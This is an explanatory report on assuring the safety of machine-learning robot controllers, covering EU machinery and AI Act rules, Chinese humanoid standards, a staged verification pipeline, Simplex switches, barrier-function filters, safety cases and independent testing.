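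The regulation makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers such systems when they are built into a machine. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work.

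Conventional safety equipment, meaning logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, is in a different part of the list. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of these products can self-certify if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. This easier route gives manufacturers a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learning out of the safety function.

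The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) limit the notified body's assessment of a machine with a built-in learning system to that system. But whether a learned braking function prevents a collision also depends on the robot's speed, load and brakes, so the manufacturer's assessment of the complete machine still has to cover how the learning system and the rest of the machine work together.

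The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because training makes a system complex and unpredictable whether or not learning continues. On this reading, most machine-learning components would fall under the stricter rules.

The wording of the European Union's regulation also supports a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, a phrase that fits a system that keeps changing after sale better than one with fixed parameters. Official guidance could clarify this but would not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters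 of the guidance on 5 November 2026. None covers AI safety functions, and in October the editors still hadn't fully agreed on a draft about them.

If a policy only moves the arm and a separate system protects people, the policy isn't a learned safety component. It still has to meet the general requirements for control systems. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the machine must not change its own settings in a way that could create one. If current technology can't achieve an objective, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

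There are additional requirements for self-evolving control systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The system's design must enable it to record data about the safety decisions of its software and retain the data for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

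An assessor can turn the limit on movement into a specification, such as "the gripper always stays inside this box". The task is harder to define for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any instruction. These requirements include neither a search for failures nor a formal proof.

Retraining a policy could make an owner take on the manufacturer's legal duties, because these duties apply to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. To meet the definition, a change must be one that the manufacturer didn't plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Retraining could therefore increase the risk without meeting this definition.

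Few of the detailed standards are ready for AI. By April 2026 the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 standards from the old directive. It planned to restrict their recognition where they didn't cover new requirements, including those on AI. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry representatives had already asked for a delay because they feared that people would interpret the new rules differently.

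At the April meeting, France also pointed out a conflict between the regulation and a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine risk assessment. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, while France understands the regulation to require physical barriers. The outcome could affect makers of robots that work without fences.

### How the AI Act applies to machinery

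The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed its own duties on learned safety components in machinery. The EU changed this in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, describes the change for machinery as a late and contentious amendment in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

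The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) removes machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

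The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose and that the developers have set in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds or require formal verification. If the Commission carries this rule over unchanged, robot makers will have to state their own thresholds before testing.

These additional requirements may start up to 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. In the meantime, manufacturers still have to meet the regulation's existing rules. They may also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. EUROGIP notes that the reform's practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

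The Council of the European Union's text also lets member states permit real-world tests of such AI systems before sale, under rules they must first submit to the Commission. It also strengthens the AI Act's link to aviation law, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advised assessors to check learned safety components against the AI Act, but this advice is out of date because it relied on an article that no longer covers machinery.

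### China's standards for humanoid robots

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for a national system of humanoid robot standards, with at least 100 key standards by 2028. The plan covers testing methods, core technologies, applications, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). It also proposes a way to grade robots' capabilities and a unique identifier for each robot. The ministry invited comments until 23 September.

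Regulators have since approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms for testing. The perception standard is a recommended (voluntary) standard that aims to make products easier to compare. A robot could do well in such a comparison and still be dangerous, just as π0.5 completed tasks while causing harm.

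Humanoids may be deployed before the standards take effect. Xinhua also reports that a government programme launched in June aims to have them in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026. The six standards take effect three months later.

### What none of them fixes

None of the published standards and laws discussed here specifies a common set of tests for learned robot policies. Researchers share benchmarks such as LIBERO, but passing one has no legal effect. China's standard for simulation platforms may help laboratories run comparable tests, although the laboratories would also have to agree on the robots, tasks and disturbances. A fixed public set of tests would also have a weakness, because developers could train their policies to pass it.

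There is also no general pass mark for a learned policy's behaviour. Suppose a camera network that must detect people and stop a robot runs on hardware that meets performance level d. If the network misses one person in a thousand and people cross the robot's path ten times an hour, it fails to stop the robot once every 100 hours on average. That is 10,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most one person in 10 million, and demonstrating this would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss.

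No document in this group requires a formal proof for learned robot controllers. A maker that supplies a proof can choose which property to prove. It could follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 correctly and still choose a property that doesn't prevent a collision, such as the braking robot's 1 m rule at 3 m/s.

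## How could the assessment be built into a deployment pipeline?

A developer may retrain a robot policy every month, and each version needs its own assessment. Software companies handle frequent changes with a deployment pipeline, a fixed series of checks that every version must pass before release. A pipeline for robot policies would run the cheapest checks first and use real robots only near the end. Most of the stages exist separately, but running all of them on every version of a learned policy is still a proposal.

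### The stages in order

| Stage | Input | Output | Stopping rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | Robot, task and site | Hazards, acceptable risks, operating domain | Every hazard has a safety requirement | Standard practice |
| 2. Specifications | Safety requirements | Formulas with thresholds | The formulas classify known good and bad runs correctly | Research projects |
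| 3. Network checks | New version, list of properties | Proofs and counterexamples | Time limit; a counterexample blocks the version | Tools exist, use on every version proposed |
| 4. Closed-loop proof | Plant equations, with a safety layer or simplified controller | Provably safe starting states | These states cover the operating domain, or the domain shrinks | Research projects |
| 5. Stress testing | Simulator, fresh random seeds, past failures | New failures, estimated failure rate | Fixed number of runs; a serious failure blocks the version | Methods exist, fixed rules proposed |
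| 6. Hardware trials | Sample of simulated scenes, including successes | Bound on the failure rate, gap between simulation and hardware | Number of trials or sequential test chosen in advance | Trials are standard, statistical rules proposed |
| 7. Limited release | A few supervised robots | Hours of use, log of interventions | Preset number of hours without a dangerous failure | In use, preset hours proposed |
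| 8. Monitoring | Data from all robots in use | Violated assumptions, new test cases | Continues until retirement; a violated assumption restricts use | Monitors exist, automatic updates to the safety argument proposed |

A team should write down the stopping rules before it sees any results, because otherwise it can keep testing until a version passes. Running the simulator with new random seeds lets the team test the controller on scenes that nobody has used for training or tuning. The team can also use the results to narrow the operating domain, for example by applying the limits on mass and friction that ROBOGATE estimates.

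Before the limited release, a team can run a new version in the background while the old one controls the robot, and compare their commands. This test is safe but open-loop. The new version's commands don't move the robot, so the comparison can't reveal the situations those commands would lead to.

A limited release detects only fairly frequent failures. If ten robots each work for 300 hours without a dangerous failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure per 1,000 hours. Performance level d requires a rate at least a thousand times lower. To support a claim of meeting that level, a developer usually needs a safety layer that works whatever the learned policy does.

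### A trusted fallback and a switch

Runtime assurance adds a simpler, trusted component that watches the learned controller in use and overrides it when needed. One common design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers safely while the system runs. It has three parts:

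- the learned controller, which normally controls the robot and needs no proof;
- a fallback controller, which may be slow or clumsy but keeps the robot safe from a known set of states;
- a switch, which decides at each step which of the two is in control.

The switch has to hand control to the fallback controller while the fallback can still recover the robot. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the switch predicts the state that the learned controller's command would put the robot in by the next step. If that state is outside the set of states from which the fallback can recover, the fallback takes over immediately.

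For the braking robot, the fallback is full braking. The switch must trigger it once the distance is 0.1v + v²/4 or less, which leaves room for the next 0.1 s of driving and for stopping. This threshold is 2.55 m at 3 m/s and 0.11 m at 0.5 m/s. The switch makes the robot safe at 3 m/s with its original network and does not override the network at low speed.

The proof is by induction. The switch lets a command through only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over from the present state, which is recoverable because the switch checked it one step earlier. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the network, so it applies equally well to a VLA with billions of parameters and still holds after retraining. The engineer only has to analyse a braking rule and a comparison between two numbers.

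The switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the network. Suppose the fallback starts braking at 2.55 m and 3 m/s. After 0.1 s the robot is 2.26 m away and moving at 2.8 m/s. Driving on for another 0.1 s would still leave it 2 cm more than it needs to stop, so the switch hands control back. The network then releases the brake, and at the next reading the fallback has to brake again. To prevent this rapid switching, Jäger and colleagues keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. A designer can also require a larger margin for handing control back than for taking it away.

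### An experiment with a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex controller on a wheeled urban delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The fallback controller steers towards a point farther along the path and has a slower and a faster version. The researchers computed in advance the states from which each version could recover, using a stability proof near the path and reachability analysis farther out. This took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop.

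They introduced faults into the main controller to force the switch to act. In simulation, they did this by reversing the controller's steering. The table shows the largest deviation from the path across all versions of the fallback. The last two columns cover circular paths only.

| How far ahead the switch looks | Equations used in the proof | Gazebo simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
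| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough in 4,000 simulated runs with the equations used in the proof. Those equations leave out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, and on the real robot the same switch acted far too late. The researchers therefore chose a longer look-ahead of 0.75 s by trial, so the robot's safety depends on tests as well as the proof. With this setting, the fallback intervened 70 times on the real robot without a violation. If these interventions were independent, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 4%.

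The researchers then put a neural network in control, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, and set the look-ahead to 0.6 s. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m from its path. Excluding false alarms at the start and end of each run, the fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. The switch's calculations took 0.03 ms on average and at most 4.2 ms, out of the 50 ms available at each step.

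### Filters based on barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the learned command entirely. A barrier-function filter instead searches at each moment for the command closest to the learned one that meets the barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink.

For the braking robot, h = d − v²/4. If the robot brakes at a m/s², h changes at the rate −v(1 − a/2). The barrier condition requires this rate to be at least −αh, which gives

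a ≥ 2(1 − αh/v).

With α = 2 per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter does not change the network's output beyond 3.75 m. At 3 m it requires braking at 1 m/s², and at 2.25 m it requires the full 2 m/s². The robot therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

The filter can fail if no permitted command meets the condition. For example, if the obstacle first comes into view at 2 m, the formula requires 2.33 m/s², more than the brake can deliver. Jäger and colleagues list other weaknesses. For some robots, finding the closest safe command is a hard optimisation problem that the filter may not solve in time. Near the boundary of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off repeatedly, which wears out the motors. Finding a valid barrier function for a complex robot with limited motor power is an open problem.

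Another design blends the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. This makes the transition smoother, but the commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the average may drive the robot straight into the post.

### What runtime assurance costs

A cautious switch sometimes intervenes when the learned controller would have been safe. In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) argue that frequent conservative shutdowns limit how well people and robots can work together. They developed a safety controller with milder responses for a welding cell at a UK company. If someone enters the guarded area while the robot or the welder is active, the controller turns off the welder, adjusts the robot's speed to the person's distance, and tells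 the person to leave. Work then resumes automatically. The researchers verified this logic with a model checker, a program that examines every state of a finite model, and then tested the code in a detailed simulation of the cell.

The switch also depends on perception to determine the robot's state. During one of the delivery robot's runs, the navigation software recalculated the path, which created an artificial bend and triggered a false alarm. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous, because a switch that relies on a camera network won't brake for a person the network fails to detect. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that perception components report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. This helps only if the network's uncertainty rises when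 it is wrong.

A walking robot has no simple fallback, because it may fall if it stops in mid-stride. It needs a second balance controller that can bring it to a stable stance from any state in which that controller might take over. A proof that this works would have to cover foot contacts, which current verification tools handle badly.

### The safety case and AMLAS

Someone has to explain why the pipeline's proofs, test results and logs together justify using the robot. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

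*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

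The team can use tests, formal verification or both for each safety requirement, but must justify the choice. If it uses a proof, it must also explain why the proved property captures the requirement and why the model represents the real system. For the braking robot at 3 m/s, this step should expose the problem with the 1 m rule, because following the rule does not ensure that the robot avoids a collision. The team must also monitor key assumptions while the system is in use. For example, if it has tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the vehicle can measure the light level and hand control to a person at dusk.

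AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies that learn by trial and error. Because such policies have no fixed training set, the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification.

Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal in 60.2% and collided in 7.56%, with an average of 16 steps in hazardous zones. A separate verification team got similar results in 500 random trials. But when the team started the vehicle close to the obstacle, the success rate was 57.6% and the average time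 in hazardous zones was 23 steps, both outside the required limits. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans.

Even before the targeted tests, the evidence was weaker than this account suggests. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 58%, which is below the requirement. An average of 16 steps in hazardous zones doesn't show that the vehicle stays within 20 steps on every mission.

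### Joining a proof, a test and a monitor

Suppose the claim is that the braking robot never hits a stationary obstacle at speeds up to 1.3 m/s. The earlier calculations put the highest safe speed at 1.37 m/s, assuming that the brake acts 0.1 s late, the sensor may overstate the distance by 0.1 m and the floor allows braking at only 1.5 m/s². The argument depends on these three assumptions, and different evidence supports each one.

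| Assumption | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network brakes at every reading from 0 to 1 m | Proof by a network verifier | The robot runs a different version of the network |
| The brake acts within 0.1 s and slows the robot at 1.5 m/s² or more | 300 test stops with the heaviest load, all within these limits | The brake wears out or the floor gets wet |
| The sensor overstates the distance by at most 0.1 m | A monitor that brakes if the reading exceeds a second sensor's by more than 0.05 m | Both sensors overstate the distance, for example at a glass door |

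The monitor works only if the second sensor overstates the distance by at most 0.05 m. Suppose the team checks this against independently measured distances in 3,000 recorded approaches and finds no larger error.

A collision requires at least one assumption to fail, so the assessor can add the upper bounds. The rule of three gives 1% for the brake and 0.1% for the second sensor, a total of 1.1% per approach. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the total has at least 90%. Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the brake, so more brake tests would lower the total most. The safety case also shows that none of this evidence covers a person walking towards the robot.

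*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence automatically and records which claims depend on which proofs, tests and assumptions. In the main example, a car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera network, and uses the middle of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the middle value is accurate whatever the camera network's value, because it is one of the two accurate values or lies between them.

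The team therefore needs to test only the remaining conditions. If these make up 20% of driving and 1,000 tests in them produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for all driving is 20% of 0.3%, or 0.06%. Testing the whole system 1,000 times without a failure would give a bound of 0.3%. The 0.06% bound depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on the 20% figure being right.

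### An agricultural robot from hazard study to operation

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, give one of the more complete examples of such a workflow, with 15 steps from the first hazard study to monitoring in the field. Their robot moves along rows of strawberry plants and treats them with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes.

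The team first modelled the task and listed hazards. The most critical was a person entering the danger zone unnoticed while the robot moved between rows. The team then used a probabilistic model of the robot, its detector and the people nearby to help set the requirements. The response depends on how close a person is and whether they have had training.

| Person detected | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
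|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Sound an alarm | Sound an alarm and slow down | Turn off the light and stop |
| Untrained | Sound an alarm and slow down | Turn off the light and stop | Turn off the light and stop |

The team modelled the safety controller as communicating state machines and used a model checker to prove that every detection leads to the right response within two time units. The proof assumes that detections arrive at most once per time unit. The check took a few seconds because the controller has few states.

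The detector is a neural network that processes camera images. In laboratory tests it classified 94% of cases correctly, above the 70% that the probabilistic model required. The team then tested the robot outdoors and in a polytunnel with simulated ultraviolet treatment. The team also wrote requirements in structured English and automatically converted them into monitors, which can stop the robot or raise an alarm if it violates a requirement.

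The proof covers what happens after a detection, not whether the detection is right. If the network fails to detect a person, the safety controller has nothing to respond to. If it classifies an untrained person in the yellow zone as trained, the robot slows down but the light stays on. The 94% figure doesn't show how often either error occurs, and the 70% threshold depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave near the robot. Operational data can test those assumptions. Adam and colleagues use near misses to revise their models and requirements.

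### What to redo after an update

Vin and colleagues argue that if a team assesses each component of the robot separately, it can keep much of its evidence after a change and needs to reassess only the components that changed.

| Change | Redo | Usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network with a Simplex switch | Network checks, stress tests, hardware comparison | Hazard analysis, proof of the switch and fallback |
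| New camera | Error limits, monitor thresholds, stress tests | Brake tests |
| Heavier load or higher speed | Hazard analysis, brake tests, set of recoverable states | Proofs about the network alone |
| New site | Hazard analysis, operating domain, hardware trials | Proofs whose assumptions still hold |

The parts of a robot also affect each other through the control loop. A retrained policy may approach people from a different angle, where an unchanged detector is less reliable. The proof of the switch still holds, but the detector's old tests no longer represent how the robot is used.

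Incremental verification reuses an old proof for a slightly different network. In the example, a verifier proved that f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 is positive for x between −1 and 1 by replacing the ReLU with the line 0.5x. If retraining changes the function to ReLU(x) − 0.52x + 0.09, the same line gives a lower bound of −0.02x + 0.09, which is at least 0.07, so the new function passes without a new search. The old line may be too loose for a heavily changed network, but it can't produce a false proof.

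Teams can also forget to repeat a proof after the system changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) warns that safety cases usually just refer to verification results, and that a change to the system doesn't automatically trigger a new verification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes software that regenerates the safety argument whenever a specification or verification result changes, and uses a nuclear inspection robot as its example. A simpler precaution is to store a digital fingerprint of the network file with each proof and block any release whose fingerprint doesn't match.

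Stress testing after an update needs both old and new scenes. Scenes that caused earlier failures form a regression set, which shows whether a repaired fault has returned. Deployed robots can supply more test cases. In the opinion article *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, recommends recording every human intervention and reviewing it as a possible sign of a weakness in the policy.

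A regression set can't measure the failure rate, because developers repair the policy until it passes. Choosing the best of several versions on the same scenes also makes the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that each fail in 10% of scenes, and tests them all on the same 100 scenes. If their failures are independent, the best version will fail in only about five of those scenes on average, but it will still fail in about 10% of new scenes. A team should therefore use the regression set only to block releases, and estimate failure rates from new scenes after it has chosen a version.

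### Who should run the tests?

Developers have to run most of the tests themselves, because they know the system best and an outside body could hardly assess every version. But they also want to release the product, and they may unintentionally train the policy to pass the tests they know.

Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, with more independence for more critical systems. At a minimum, the developers must not see the verification data. For higher risks, a different team or organisation may need to do the verification. Imrie and colleagues' verification team found the problem near the obstacle partly because its plan included a situation missing from the developers' plan.

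An outside assessor could check the developer's proofs with a small separate program, replay a sample of the reported failures, and run the final version on seeds kept secret from the developer, rather than repeat all of the developer's work. In the falsification competition, an organiser already checks the failures that teams report. The assessor should also examine the hazard analysis and specifications, because later tests can't reveal a harm that no rule covers.

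When the assessor rejects a version, the developer needs to know why in order to repair it, but the explanation reveals some of the secret test scenes, so the next version needs new ones. One compromise is to release the scenes the controller failed for the regression set and draw new scenes of the same kinds for the next assessment.
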